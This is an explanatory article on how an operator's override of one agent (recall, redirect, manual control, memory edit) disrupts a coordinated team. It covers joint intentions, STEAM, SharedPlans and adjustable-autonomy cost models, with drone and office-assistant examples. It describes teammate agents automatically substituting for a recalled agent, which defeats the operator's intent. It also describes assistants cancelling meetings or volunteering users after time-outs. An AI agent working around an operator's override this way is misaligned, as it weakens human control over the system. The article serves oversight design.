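# How human intervention on one agent disrupts a coordinated team

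## What a team of agents shares and what an override changes

In computer science and robotics, an agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal. Agents form a team when they share a goal and rely on one another's actions to reach it. An operator, the person who supervises the agents, can usually intervene. Intervening on one agent can harm the rest of the team because the others have planned around what that agent was going to do. Researchers have seen this problem in simulated helicopters, field robots, swarms and, most recently, groups of language models that divide up a job.

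Suppose three drones are bringing medical supplies to a flooded village. A scout flies ahead, surveys the site and reports where it is safe to land. Two carriers wait at a holding point with the cargo and fly in once they have the report. Ten minutes into the survey, the operator hears by phone that a rescue helicopter is about to cross the area, and recalls the scout. The recall is sensible and the scout obeys it, but the carriers keep hovering at the holding point, running down their batteries while they wait for a report that will not come.

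A company of simulated attack helicopters, each with its own software pilot, had similar failures in the mid-1990s. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* lists breakdowns from demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996. In one, the company halted while a single scout flew forward. The scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest waited indefinitely for its message. In another, only the scout reached the holding area. It surveyed the battle position anyway, then waited indefinitely for a company that no longer existed. No human had intervened in either case, but recalling a scout can also leave the others waiting for a message that never comes. A recall is worse in one respect, because the scout is still intact. Tambe later gave the pilots a rule for inferring from a teammate's destruction that it can no longer do its part, and a rule of that kind would not apply to a recalled scout.

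### Roles, constraints and the shared plan

A role is the part of the joint task that one agent does. The scout surveys, and each carrier delivers. A coordination constraint is a condition that links roles. It may set an order (survey before delivery), require a simultaneous start (two robots lifting one beam) or limit a shared resource, such as a budget.

Tambe's program for the helicopter pilots, STEAM, has a compact notation for such links, and it fits the drones. Let S stand for "the scout does its part", C1 and C2 for the same of each carrier, and D for the delivery. If one load is enough for the village, then:

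D ⇔ S ∧ (C1 ∨ C2), with C1 ⇒ S and C2 ⇒ S

In words, the delivery succeeds exactly when the scout and at least one carrier do their parts, and neither carrier can do its part without the scout. If the operator recalls one carrier, the delivery still goes ahead. Recalling the scout makes the delivery impossible and prevents both carriers from doing their parts. The damage therefore depends more on the overridden agent's place in the formula than on how much work it was doing.

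The shared plan, the common understanding of who does what, contains little detail about how each agent does its own part. Under Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's SharedPlans theory, as Tambe summarises it, all members agree on the overall recipe, but when a step belongs to one agent, the others need only believe that this agent has some way of doing it. (A drone "believes" or "assumes" something only in the sense that its program stores an entry and acts on it.) The carriers therefore have no copy of the scout's route, only an entry that the scout is surveying and will report. The drones also have no common memory where somebody could correct that entry for all of them at once. In STEAM, each agent keeps its own copy of what the team takes for granted, and messages keep the copies alike. The operator's recall reached the scout but did not change the carriers' copies.

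### Traffic, convoys and fleets

Only some groups of agents are exposed in this way. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, use cars to distinguish teams from other coordinated groups. Drivers in ordinary traffic act at the same time and are coordinated by signs and rules of the road, but they are not a team. Drivers who set out somewhere as a convoy are. If the police pull over a car in ordinary traffic, only that driver is delayed, but if they pull over the lead car of a convoy, the drivers behind it may no longer know where to go.

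*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes how a team can fail if each member intends to take part only as long as the other does. In its example, driver A leads, and driver B follows until B knows the way home. If A makes a turn, B may wrongly conclude that A can no longer lead, and make other plans. If B pulls over with car trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on. Even if A would stop, B cannot be sure of it, and may keep driving a failing car for fear that A would misread the stop.

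In a proper convoy, on their account, B signals after recognising the way, and until then A assumes B is still following. The formal version is a joint commitment, a goal that members may drop only after making the reason known to each other. Because silence means "no change", nobody has to keep announcing that all is well. But if an operator pulls out one agent without a signal, its teammates will assume it is still taking part.

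Agents in a fleet can work independently, like drivers in traffic. If three drones each photograph a different field, recalling one loses only the photographs of its field, even if the drones share an owner and an operator. *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* (Korsah, Stentz and Dias, 2013) gives a more exact test, based on what the value of a robot's task depends on. It may depend on no other task, or only on tasks in the same robot's schedule, as when one stop lies on the way to the next. In either case, an override loses only that robot's work. With cross-schedule dependencies, the value also depends on what other robots do, so the loss spreads to their work. A further class covers jobs that robots can divide in several ways, each with its own dependencies.

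Many real groups fall somewhere between a fleet and a convoy, and it matters how tightly their agents are linked. *RELIC* (2026) studied planning agents that pass reusable principles through a shared channel, and tested what happens when the guidance in that channel is misleading. Several agents could adopt the same faulty principle, and the effect was strongest on tightly coupled tasks, where one poor decision changes what the other roles can still do. The experimenters corrupted the channel and did not override any agent, so the result concerns how errors spread within a team, whatever their origin.

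### Four kinds of override

An override is an operator's action that changes what one agent does while bypassing the team's own process for changing its plan. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed 22 existing systems and found interruption, takeover and editable memory among the recurring features of their interfaces. Together, these abilities let an operator stop an agent, give it a new goal or task, control it by hand, or edit what it knows. How much of the change teammates can see varies considerably.

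The scout was stopped, and the carriers can observe, at most, that its messages have ceased. Silence is normal during a survey, so until one would usually be finished they assume that the report is on its way. A pause looks the same from outside, and the carriers cannot tell a delay of one minute from the end of the mission, though the harm done by waiting depends on which it is. Feng and colleagues add that systems must also handle an action already in progress, by aborting at once, finishing the current step or rolling it back. If a scout stops after sending half its map, the carriers may take the blank half for clear ground unless the file includes a warning. Throttling, the mildest intervention that the Singapore document mentions, is even harder to notice, because the slowed agent's messages keep coming and its teammates keep the old arrival time in their schedules.

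Suppose instead that the operator sends the scout to look for a missing person on the far bank. The carriers see a healthy drone, airborne and updating its position, so they will assume that the survey continues. They may also assume that the airspace over the far bank is empty and plan a path through it. A rule that treats radio silence as a warning doesn't help, because the scout is still transmitting. The Singapore document recommends a way to redirect an agent mid-task without ending the whole workflow. This is clearly useful, but it also leaves the other agents following the old plan.

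*MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter et al., 2026) describes a system for one operator and five exploring robots that separates team-wide changes from individual ones. At the mission level, the operator sets priorities among the robots' shared objectives, which affects the whole team. At the task level, the operator sends one robot to a particular spot or disables one of its actions, and only these commands are overrides.

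The same system has a driver level for manual control, in which the operator moves the robot directly and the robot pursues no task of its own, although background functions may still keep it from walking into an obstacle. In the final 40-minute field test, manual control took up 17.0% of the mission time for one robot, 12.4% for another and 0.1% for a third. A teammate can observe that a manually controlled robot is moving, in roughly the right place, with its cameras on. It may wrongly assume that the robot is following the plan and will keep to its announced path or take the next job on its list. Status labels may not prevent this mistake, because they can be wrong. One robot in the field test was labelled "planning" for 80.8% of the mission, probably because its software had failed to confirm a claim, although it spent much of that time carrying out its tasks. Nobody had overridden that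 robot, but the label would have misled any teammate that relied on it.

Editing what an agent knows leaves the least trace. The operator may correct the scout's map or delete a wrong inference from a language model's memory, the kind of case Feng and colleagues have in mind. The agent goes on moving and reporting as before, so its teammates assume that its picture of the world still matches theirs. Even an accurate correction can do harm. If the operator marks a field as flooded on the scout's map alone, the scout may leave that field out of its report as obviously unusable, while the carriers, whose maps show it dry, keep it as their emergency landing place.

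An operator of software agents can sometimes choose between a private edit and a public one. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets a user pause a team of language-model agents and send a new message to one agent or to all of them. Agents do not see each other's internal notes, or "thoughts", so they learn of a teammate's private instruction only from what that teammate sends or does next. If the user instead edits an earlier message, the tool returns every agent to approximately its saved state at that point, and the whole team continues from the altered version. Drones in flight cannot be returned to an earlier state in this way.

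### Direct and indirect loss

The direct loss from an override is the overridden agent's unfinished work, here the part of the survey that the scout did not complete. The indirect loss is what its teammates lose, here the carriers' time and battery charge and the supplies they do not deliver. The indirect loss is zero when agents are fully independent, but in a team it can be much larger than the direct loss, as it was for Tambe's helicopters, where one missing scout immobilised the rest of the team.

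Part of the indirect loss would occur even if the carriers knew everything, because the village gets no delivery that afternoon if no other drone can do the survey. The hovering, however, comes entirely from a false entry about the scout, and one message would have prevented most of it. Miscoordination is the usual word for a violated coordination constraint and the loss it causes the team. It covers both cases, but the first needs a substitute for the missing role and the second needs information.

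The field campaign of Oberacker and colleagues gives an idea of how losing a robot affects a team when no false entry is involved. Early on, water damage disabled one of three scouts, the only robot that could detect rocks automatically. This happened before the final test began, so no other robot was relying on it. The other two scouts could still explore, and the team completed 82.3% of its measurement tasks, but the operator had to mark the targets by hand and was busy for 78.2% of the mission. The researchers attribute a significant rise in workload to the loss, but they give no figure for a comparable mission with the scout working, so the size of the rise is unclear.

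### Why people override

Operators accept these disruptions because they often know something the agents do not. *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes two occasions for a user to step in, when the system has failed and needs a small correction and when the user has more experience than the system. In the paper, software assistants arrange meetings and demonstrations for staff at a research institute. In one example, two assistants each volunteer a junior user for a demonstration, but a head of department wants somebody more senior. The head overrules the team's decision but not the assistants' individual decisions to volunteer their users, neither of which was wrong.

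Often the agents' sensors cannot supply the missing knowledge. In the *MOSAIC* test, the operator chose where the robots should explore because a person could take in distant terrain and wider context that onboard sensors have trouble capturing. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) also credits operators with foresight, awareness of context and a sense of priorities, and cites search-and-rescue missions in which redirecting robots improved their coverage.

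Outside robotics, *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people act on such knowledge. It studied a trial at Georgia State University in which software flagged students at risk and human advisers decided what to do. Using logs of 5,269 meetings, it tested whether the advisers' choices were linked to students' later results in ways that the data available to an algorithm could not explain. Advisers plausibly used knowledge missing from that data to target about two in three interventions, and their notes mention things like money trouble, personal circumstances and career goals. Passing this test does not prove expertise, although expert choices must pass it.

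A rule against intervening would lose that knowledge, but people can also supply it through the team's shared task list. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues tested this with four simulated vehicles searching for moving targets. Operators added tasks or changed priorities rather than steering single vehicles, and the vehicles then divided the new list among themselves by bidding. People who altered about 30% of the automatic plans found up to 50% more targets than an operator instructed to accept every plan. That figure comes from only the nine of 31 participants who reviewed plans when prompted. They were also the best performers, so a typical operator might gain less. Human input made no measurable difference to neutralising hostile targets.

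None of those changes was an override, because each went through the team's own planner. An operator may well still press the recall button when a helicopter is minutes away. But if the operator in the flood had closed the airspace in the team's plan, the carriers would have learned of the closure at the same time as the scout.

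## How an override breaks a joint commitment

The carriers can treat silence as "no change" because any member of a joint commitment that stops taking part has to tell the others. Whether a recalled scout has to tell them depends on what the recall did to its stored goals and beliefs. The answer can be derived from the theory of joint intentions, which Cohen and Levesque developed around 1990. Tambe later built the theory into software that also looks for a replacement when a member drops out, and replacing a recalled scout can defeat the purpose of the recall.

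### The joint persistent goal

Levesque and colleagues first define a persistent goal for a single agent. The agent has a persistent goal p if it believes p is false, wants p to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes p has come true or never will. It may also drop the goal if it comes to believe that q, its reason for having the goal, no longer holds.

Replacing "belief" with "mutual belief" in this definition does not produce a workable definition of a team's goal, as Levesque and colleagues explain. (A mutual belief is something all members believe, believe that the others believe, and so on.) Suppose one carrier discovers on its own that the landing site has collapsed. It cannot keep a goal it believes to be impossible, so the members no longer all have the goal. But the new definition requires them all to keep the goal until everybody knows it is impossible, so by that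 definition they never had a joint commitment.

Their solution is the weak goal. A member has p as a weak goal if it is still pursuing p in the ordinary way, or if it believes that p is achieved or impossible and has the goal of making that belief mutual. A team has a joint persistent goal when three conditions hold:

1. The members mutually believe that p is currently false.
2. They mutually believe that they all want p to become true.
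3. Until they mutually believe that p is achieved, that p is impossible or that q no longer holds, they go on mutually believing that each of them has p at least as a weak goal.

For two agents, the definition in symbols is:

JPG(p, q) ⇔ MB(¬p) ∧ MG(p) ∧ UNTIL[MB(p) ∨ MB(□¬p) ∨ MB(¬q), WMG(p)]

MB stands for mutual belief, MG for the mutual goal in the second condition, and WMG for the mutual belief in weak goals in the third. □¬p means that p will never be true, and UNTIL[a, b] means that b stays true until a becomes true.

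The escape clause, q, usually gives the reason for the goal, such as the village's need for supplies, but Levesque and colleagues point out that it can also give an expiry date. Once the members mutually believe that q is false, the commitment ends, even if the delivery is still possible.

The duty to inform follows as a theorem. If a member privately comes to believe that the goal p is achieved or impossible, it drops its commitment to p and commits to making this belief mutual, and it keeps that new commitment until the belief is mutual. The 1990 weak goal covers only these two discoveries. *Commitments and conventions* (Jennings, 1993) describes Cohen and Levesque's 1991 version, in which a member has the same duty if it finds the goal irrelevant because q is false.

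Teammates must not give up just because they suspect that somebody else has. Levesque and colleagues defend this rule because an agent can count on its partner to tell it if it is wasting its effort, and because the joint project would collapse if everybody quit at the first doubt. The hovering carriers are therefore following the theory, and only the scout's message can release them.

For simplicity, the 1990 paper assumes that members can always reach the correct mutual belief eventually, which is false if the operator's recall also shuts down the scout's radio. It also assumes that an agent never changes its mind after concluding that a goal is impossible, which fits a permanent shutdown better than a pause. Even without an override, real systems can only approximate the theory. Jennings cites a proof that agents cannot attain mutual belief when messages may get lost or arrive after an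 uncertain delay.

### SharedPlans and conventions

*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) explains teamwork without a special joint attitude. Its SharedPlans theory distinguishes between intending to do something and intending that something be the case. In the main example, Kate and Dan cook dinner together. Kate intends to make the appetizer and also intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna. If she thinks he may be held up and that she could free him by picking up his child, she will consider doing so.

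The same attitude explains why a member would report its own failure. If Dan finds that he cannot make the lasagna, Kate will not know until he tells her. He will consider telling her as long as he still intends that they make dinner together and believes that telling her would help. If he has given up on the dinner, he may still explain himself, perhaps because he wants her to cook with him again, but the theory does not require it. Grosz and Kraus prefer this to Cohen and Levesque's duty, which they find too rigid, and they note that designers can build agents of either kind.

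Jennings also objects that Cohen and Levesque's definition combines commitments with conventions. A commitment is a pledge to do something, and a convention is a rule for when to reconsider the pledge and whom to tell. Separating them lets a designer change the rule without changing what it means to be committed. One of his sample conventions, for teams with little bandwidth, requires an agent that drops a commitment as unattainable or pointless to tell the agents whose work strictly depends on it. The agent tells those that would merely have benefited only if there is spare bandwidth.

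For joint commitments, he sets minimum rules for every member. A member has to tell all the others if its commitment to the shared objective changes, or if it still wants the objective but will no longer pursue it with this team. A member that learns of such a change in a teammate has to check whether the joint commitment is still viable. Pledges alone give little protection, as broken promises among today's language-model agents also suggest.

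Designers must separately choose how readily agents reconsider their plans. Jennings cites experiments by Kinny and Georgeff in which "bold" agents that never reconsidered did better than cautious ones. A more sophisticated convention for reconsidering became considerably more useful when conditions changed fast.

### Three readings of the recall

Suppose the joint goal p is the delivery, the reason q is the village's need, and the operator's command is "return to base". These theories deal with members that change their own minds, so we have to infer how they apply to an operator's command. The result depends on what the scout's program does with the command.

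The program may leave the scout's goals unchanged and only give the operator control of its flight. The scout then still has the delivery as an ordinary goal, the third condition holds, and the scout has no duty to say anything. That duty begins only if the scout concludes that the delivery has become impossible, which it could infer from D ⇔ S ∧ (C1 ∨ C2) if its program records S, the scout's part, as false. A program that treats the recall as a temporary interruption would leave S undecided, and the carriers would keep waiting. Under SharedPlans, the carriers are more likely to hear something, because the scout still intends that the team deliver and would at least consider telling them.

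If the command instead replaces the goal, the program deletes the delivery and inserts the flight home. The scout has learned nothing about the delivery, so it lacks the belief that would trigger the duty to inform. It is neither pursuing the delivery nor trying to report on it, which breaks the third condition. The carriers cannot detect the breach and have no reason to stop waiting. In Grosz and Kraus's terms, the scout has opted out, and it probably has no remaining intention that would lead it to explain. Jennings's minimum convention covers this case, because a change of commitment triggers it, whatever the cause. But the convention helps only if the designers store it where the operator's command cannot overwrite it.

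The joint goal may also have become irrelevant, for example because a truck has already reached the village. Under the 1991 definition, a scout that knows this must make it known, and the carriers can then go home. But the order "return to base" doesn't give the scout a reason to pass on. In the original story, the village still needed its supplies, and the operator recalled the scout because a helicopter was about to cross the area. If the scout had guessed that the delivery was irrelevant and reported that, it would have ended a mission that the operator only meant to delay.

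The duty to inform is clearest when the goal has become irrelevant and the scout knows it. A scout that is only prevented from acting may or may not have the duty, and under Cohen and Levesque's theory, a scout whose goal has been replaced does not.

### Nine breakdowns in simulated helicopter teams

Tambe's list of helicopter failures contains nine cases, including the crashed scout and the scout that waited for a company that no longer existed. In two others, a pilot did not share important information. In one, a commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. In the other, a pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without reporting it, so the company planned an unnecessary detour. The commander's case is the closest to a recall, since an undamaged agent left for a reason the others did not know.

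In three cases the team never properly formed a joint commitment. One pilot processed its orders before the rest and flew off alone. Some members missed the commander's instructions because they were busy when they arrived. Two companies accidentally shared radio channels, so one of them missed its commander's first message and hung indefinitely.

In the remaining two breakdowns, the company failed to notice that a role was empty or that nobody could perform it. In one, the orders assigned no scout, and the company waited at the holding point for a scout's report that never came. In the other, every helicopter ran out of ammunition, and the company failed to infer that the mission could not continue. Four of the nine breakdowns ended with agents waiting indefinitely.

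Tambe's group first wrote a special coordination plan for each such failure, but new failures kept appearing. STEAM replaced these plans with 283 general rules about teamwork. The office assistants in the Electric Elves project later used STEAM.

### How STEAM notices and fills a gap

In STEAM, a team normally starts a joint step only after the leader has announced it and every member has confirmed. This procedure would have prevented the pilot from flying off alone. Each agent has its own copy of the team's shared picture, and once the step is under way, a member can end it only by updating that picture. If a pilot learns something that ends the step and its copy does not contain it, the program creates a goal to broadcast it. For example, a pilot that sees tanks on the route tells the others to end the planned flight and evade, and gives the tanks' position and direction.

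Designers describe the links between roles with three relations, and the full formula for the drones uses all three. In S ∧ (C1 ∨ C2), the AND-combination needs every role and the OR-combination needs just one. The clauses C1 ⇒ S and C2 ⇒ S are role dependencies, meaning that C1 and C2 each depend on S. When an agent learns that a teammate has failed in its role, it checks these relations to see whether the team can still achieve the joint step.

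The team first has to learn of the failure, and a recall makes that harder. STEAM treats a role as failed if nobody is assigned to it or if every member of the responsible subteam is out of action. It can also rely on announcements from teammates. In simulated soccer, another of Tambe's test domains, there was no sign as obvious as a destroyed helicopter. Players had to infer from one another's movements who was still doing their part, and they sometimes missed their own teammates' failures. The carriers would have much the same problem after a recall.

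If the failure makes the joint step unachievable, the whole team takes on the repair as a new joint step. When a single role is responsible, the agents look for a substitute:

1. They compare the role's requirements with their own capabilities and those of their teammates, leaving out the agent or subteam that caused the failure.
2. They rule out any candidate whose present role is already critical to the team.
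3. A remaining candidate takes the role and announces this to everyone. A subteam's leader can volunteer the whole subteam.
4. The substitute drops its old role and any commitments that conflict with the new one.

Suppose either carrier could do the survey. One load is enough for the village, so neither carrier's delivery role is critical while the other remains available. One could take over as scout and leave the delivery to the other. If no substitute exists, STEAM declares a complete failure, which in the helicopter missions meant returning to base.

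With STEAM, a subteam volunteered when the orders had assigned no scout. Neither the company whose scout crashed nor the scout that had lost its company could repair its team, but both went home instead of waiting. Tambe reports that STEAM avoided almost all the earlier failures in benchmark runs. Even when a role can be refilled, Jennings writes, the agent that steps in may have to delay or abandon other commitments, and those delays can spread to other agents.

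### When a message is worth sending

Broadcasting every change would satisfy the duty to inform, but it would use bandwidth and could reveal a team's position to an enemy. STEAM therefore compares the cost of a message with the expected cost of staying silent. Let B be the team's reward for ending a joint step properly, Cc the cost of the message, τ the probability that the teammates do not already know, and Cmt the penalty for miscoordination if they don't. Sending the message is worth B − Cc, and staying silent is worth B − τ·Cmt. An agent should therefore send it when:

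τ·Cmt > Cc

If a needless wait by the carriers would be 20 times as bad as sending a message, the scout should report its recall whenever there is more than a 5% chance that they have not heard. STEAM itself uses only low, medium and high values. In good visibility, its pilots do not report reaching a waypoint, because the others have probably seen it and little depends on it. They report enemy tanks even when the others have probably seen them, because a mistake would do so much harm.

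The estimate of τ could be wrong in an override. STEAM assumes that agents in the same place see the same things, and it relies on its designers to describe who can hear which radio channel. If they forgot to include the operator's private link to the scout, the program might treat the carriers as having heard the recall too, and not tell them about it.

A second formula covers events that may or may not end the joint step. If δ is the probability that the event ends the step and Cn is the nuisance of a false alarm, an agent should announce the end when δ·τ·Cmt > Cc + (1 − δ)·Cn. When δ is low, the agent can send a weaker message saying that the step is under threat, which causes no nuisance but brings less benefit. STEAM uses these threat messages when an agent fails in its own role. A scout that is prevented from surveying could therefore warn the carriers without first concluding that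 the delivery is impossible.

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) notes that joint intentions theory is not claimed to be optimal. The paper contrasts STEAM's selective rule with an earlier system by Jennings, whose agents reported that a joint goal had been achieved as soon as they believed it had.

Tambe tested the selective rule on companies of four helicopters. A "balanced" team followed the rule, a "cautious" team always communicated, and a "reckless" team sent a message only when the penalty for miscoordination was high. All three used the same cost settings. They flew under six conditions:

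- a normal mission;
- a mission in which every member could hear messages that superiors normally sent to the commander alone;
- the same shared channel, with a higher cost per message;
- the same channel and cost, with less need for a simultaneous attack;
- a normal mission in poor visibility;
- poor visibility, with the option of halting at certain points.

The balanced team completed its mission under all six conditions, sending fewer messages when each message carried a high penalty and more when visibility was poor. The cautious team also succeeded every time, but it sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team failed. Under normal conditions, it got stuck on the way to the battle position because one necessary message was never sent. With the shared channel, which Tambe had designed to get this team moving again, it reached the position, but other messages were missing and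 some members were stranded there. The team's progress with the shared channel suggests that an operator could send a recall command to the whole team so that the scout wouldn't have to report its own recall.

In further runs, Tambe varied the size of the team while holding total computing power constant. The simulation could not run cautious teams in real time with more than six attack helicopters, or with more than seven aircraft in a second domain where escorts protected troop transports. A reckless team initially managed the transport missions with only one or two messages. When Tambe made the transports arrive late at the meeting point, the balanced team coped but the reckless team did not.

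These experiments are good evidence for selective communication, at least in simulation. They are weaker evidence for repair, where the main evidence is that STEAM handled the earlier breakdowns. None of them tested an operator recalling an agent.

### Removing the agent or cancelling the task

Suppose the carriers run STEAM and learn that the scout has left. A carrier that can do the survey, and whose present role is not critical, volunteers to take over, announces the change and flies into the path of the rescue helicopter. The repair has worked as designed, but the operator now has another drone in the helicopter's path.

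This hazard is an inference from the repair rules, since Tambe does not discuss such a case. The agents look for a substitute that is capable and free. They exclude the agent that caused the failure, but they do not check whether somebody wanted the task to stop. SharedPlans carries a similar risk. If no agent is assigned to a task, each member that intends that somebody do it will consider doing it or persuading another to do so.

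The theories already make the distinction the operator needs, between a joint step that has become unachievable and one that has become irrelevant. In STEAM, an unachievable step triggers repair, while an irrelevant one ends. Jennings describes a fuller convention, called joint responsibility, that makes much the same distinction. Team members drop both the objective and the plan if the motivation for the objective has gone, but if only the plan has failed, they look for a new one, with a different team if necessary.

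An override should therefore specify whether it removes the agent or cancels the task. If the scout has a faulty motor, the operator wants it out of the air but would welcome a carrier taking over the survey. If a truck has already delivered the supplies, no agent should take over the delivery. A team that mistakes a removal for a cancellation will abandon a delivery it could have completed, and a team that makes the opposite mistake may send a carrier with supplies that have already arrived.

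A cancellation also has to specify which task it covers. If the operator cancels only the survey, the team still has the delivery as a joint goal and may look for another way to achieve it. In the flood, the operator wanted only a delay, not a substitute scout or an end to the delivery, so closing the airspace would have suited that aim better than either kind of override.

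## Teammates waiting while a human decides

An operator who only wants to delay a delivery still has to decide when the scout may continue. Until then the carriers have to wait, even if they know about the pause. Teammates can also be left waiting when an agent asks a person for help and the person is slow to answer. Researchers study both the asking and the waiting under the name adjustable autonomy. An agent with adjustable autonomy changes how much it decides for itself by passing some decisions to a person or another agent and sometimes taking them back. Passing a decision either way is called a transfer of control.

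With one agent and one user, the main question is whether the user's better judgement is worth the interruption. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, also consider how the wait affects teammates whose work depends on the answer. Most earlier systems used what they call a one-shot transfer of control, in which the agent either decides alone or hands the decision to a person and waits, without changing course later. If the person cannot be reached, the agent cannot do its part and its teammates are stuck, but if it decides alone to spare them the wait, it may decide badly.

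### Electric Elves and the five-minute time-out

The three researchers had seen both failures in the Electric Elves project's office assistants, which they used themselves. Each member of a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute had an assistant, called Friday. The assistants arranged meetings, found presenters, ordered lunch and tracked where people were. They reached their users through dialog boxes on office computers, mobile phones and handheld Palm devices, and coordinated with one another through STEAM.

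The most common and hardest decision was whether a user would get to a meeting on time. Everyone has to start a meeting together, so one late person wastes everybody's time, but postponing the meeting disrupts everybody's schedule. The user usually knew the answer better than Friday did, but was often away from the desk.

In the first version, each Friday recorded about a dozen features of each situation and the action its user preferred. From these examples it learned a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an action. A second tree determined when to leave the decision to the user. Early trials looked promising, but whenever the second tree left a decision to the user, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer. When none came, the other attendees had gone to the meeting room for nothing.

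The researchers then added a time-out. If the user had not answered after five minutes, Friday acted on its own. This worked better, but once the assistants were running day and night, there were four serious failures:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to choose.
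- One Friday postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, again after a time-out and on the basis of too few examples.

The time-out limited the waiting, but it also made Friday decide after five minutes, even when its decision was likely to be bad. In the second and fourth cases, a short postponement would have given the user more time to answer and done little harm. The assistant that postponed a meeting almost 50 times was correctly applying a rule it had learned. But it did not account for the nuisance to the other attendees, and it did not plan far enough ahead to choose one long delay, which would have been better than about four hours of short ones.

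### Putting a price on the wait

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that the agent follows until somebody makes the decision. A step can give control to a person, give it back to the agent or change the team's arrangements. They write a strategy as a string of letters, so H(5)A means "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then let the agent decide". This is the time-out rule that failed.

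Their model compares strategies using four ingredients:

- Decision quality, Q, is the expected value of a decision, after allowing for possible mistakes and what they would cost. Q_H is the human's and Q_A the agent's.
- The response probability, r(t), describes how likely the human is to answer at each moment t.
- The wait cost, W(t), is what the team has lost if the decision is still pending at time t. It never falls, and it stops rising at a deadline, when the delay has done all the damage it can.
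- The action D changes a coordination constraint, for example by moving a meeting. (It has nothing to do with the D for delivery in the drones' formula.) It moves the team v minutes further from the deadline, at a price c.

If the agent decides at once, the team gets the value of that decision less any wait cost already due:

U(A) = Q_A(0) − W(0)

If the agent asks the human and waits for as long as it takes, the expected utility is an average over all possible response times:

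U(H) = ∫₀^∞ r(t) · [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt

If the agent takes the decision back at time T, the average covers only answers that arrive before T, and a second term covers the case in which none does:

U(H(T)A) = ∫₀^T r(t) · [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) · [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

The last strategy, HDHA, changes the coordination constraint at time d, leaves the question with the human and takes the decision back at T:

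U(HDHA) = ∫₀^d r(t) · [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt
+ ∫_d^T r(t) · [Q_H(t) − W(d) + W(d−v) − W(t−v) − c] dt
+ P(no answer by T) · [Q_A(T) − W(d) + W(d−v) − W(T−v) − c]

The long brackets contain two losses from waiting. The team has already lost W(d) by the time of the change, and D does not reverse that loss. After the change, losses build up as if it were v minutes earlier, so the team loses only a further W(t−v) − W(d−v) between d and t.

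### A worked example

Suppose the scout has found two places to land and asks the operator which to use, while the carriers hover. The operator's choice is worth 10 and the scout's own choice is worth 4. The operator's response time is exponentially distributed with a mean of ten minutes, so an answer is equally likely in the next minute however long the scout has already waited. The harm from waiting t minutes is 0.05t², with no upper limit. It is 5 after ten minutes and 20 after twenty, because hovering does more harm as the batteries run down.

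If the scout decides at once, the result is worth 4. If it waits for the operator, however long that takes, the expected result is 0. A wait of exactly ten minutes would reduce the result by only 5, but some waits are much longer, and the loss grows with the square of the waiting time t. The average of t² is 200, so the average loss is 10, which cancels the value of the operator's choice.

With these numbers, the formula for taking the decision back after T minutes simplifies to (T + 4) · e^(−T/10), which peaks at about 5.5 when T = 6. The operator answers within six minutes in 45% of cases, and the scout chooses in the other 55%.

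If six minutes pass without an answer, the penalty for waiting has reached 1.8, so deciding now is worth 4 − 1.8 = 2.2. The scout can instead have the carriers move the landing back by six minutes and ask again. This lowers the value by 0.5 but restarts the waiting penalty from zero. The best plan is then again to wait six minutes and decide, which is worth 5.5 as before. After subtracting the 1.8 and the 0.5, the scout can expect 3.2 instead of 2.2. Since it reaches this point in 55% of cases, the value of the whole strategy rises from about 5.5 to about 6.0.

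The example also helps explain why a fixed time-out can work well for months and then lead to a cancelled meeting with the director. If the scout's own choice is worth 4, a five-minute limit yields 5.46, almost as much as the best possible limit. If a mistake would be so serious that the scout's choice is worth −10, the same limit yields −3.0, while a twenty-minute limit yields 1.4. Scerri and colleagues similarly concluded that their own time-out did well when Friday's decisions were about as good as the user's, but very badly when the user's were ten times as good.

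### When the agent should take control back

In the example, another minute of waiting has a one-in-ten chance of improving the decision by 6, an expected gain of 0.6. The loss from another minute is 0.1t, where t is the number of minutes already waited, so it reaches 0.6 at minute six. After that, the loss from waiting longer exceeds the expected gain.

Scerri and colleagues prove a more general condition for whether the agent should ever take back control. It should eventually do so if, at some moment, the expected loss from leaving the decision with the human from then on is greater than the difference in quality between the human's decision and the agent's. This is more likely when the loss from waiting rises faster, the two decisions are closer in quality, or the human is less responsive.

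If waiting loses the team the same amount every minute and the chance of an answer stays the same, each minute of waiting is as good or as bad as the one before. An agent that is right to start waiting should then never take control back. For example, if the carriers' wait loses the team a constant 0.3 a minute and each further minute brings an expected gain of 0.6, the scout should still be waiting in the fortieth minute. Handing over control once and waiting indefinitely is therefore sometimes the best strategy, even in a team, although it failed in Electric Elves.

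A coordination change is worth making if it reduces the expected harm from waiting by more than the disruption it causes. It helps most when the human is moderately likely to answer, because extra time is unnecessary if they are about to reply and useless if they are out of reach. Any number of changes can be optimal, depending on the circumstances. In the example, moving the landing at minute six is worthwhile if the disruption is below about 1.5. If the disruption stayed at 0.5 per move, the scout could justify moving the landing every six minutes for as long as the operator was silent, much like the Friday that postponed a meeting almost 50 times. If it rose to 2 for the second move because the carriers had already rearranged their flights once, the scout should stop after the first.

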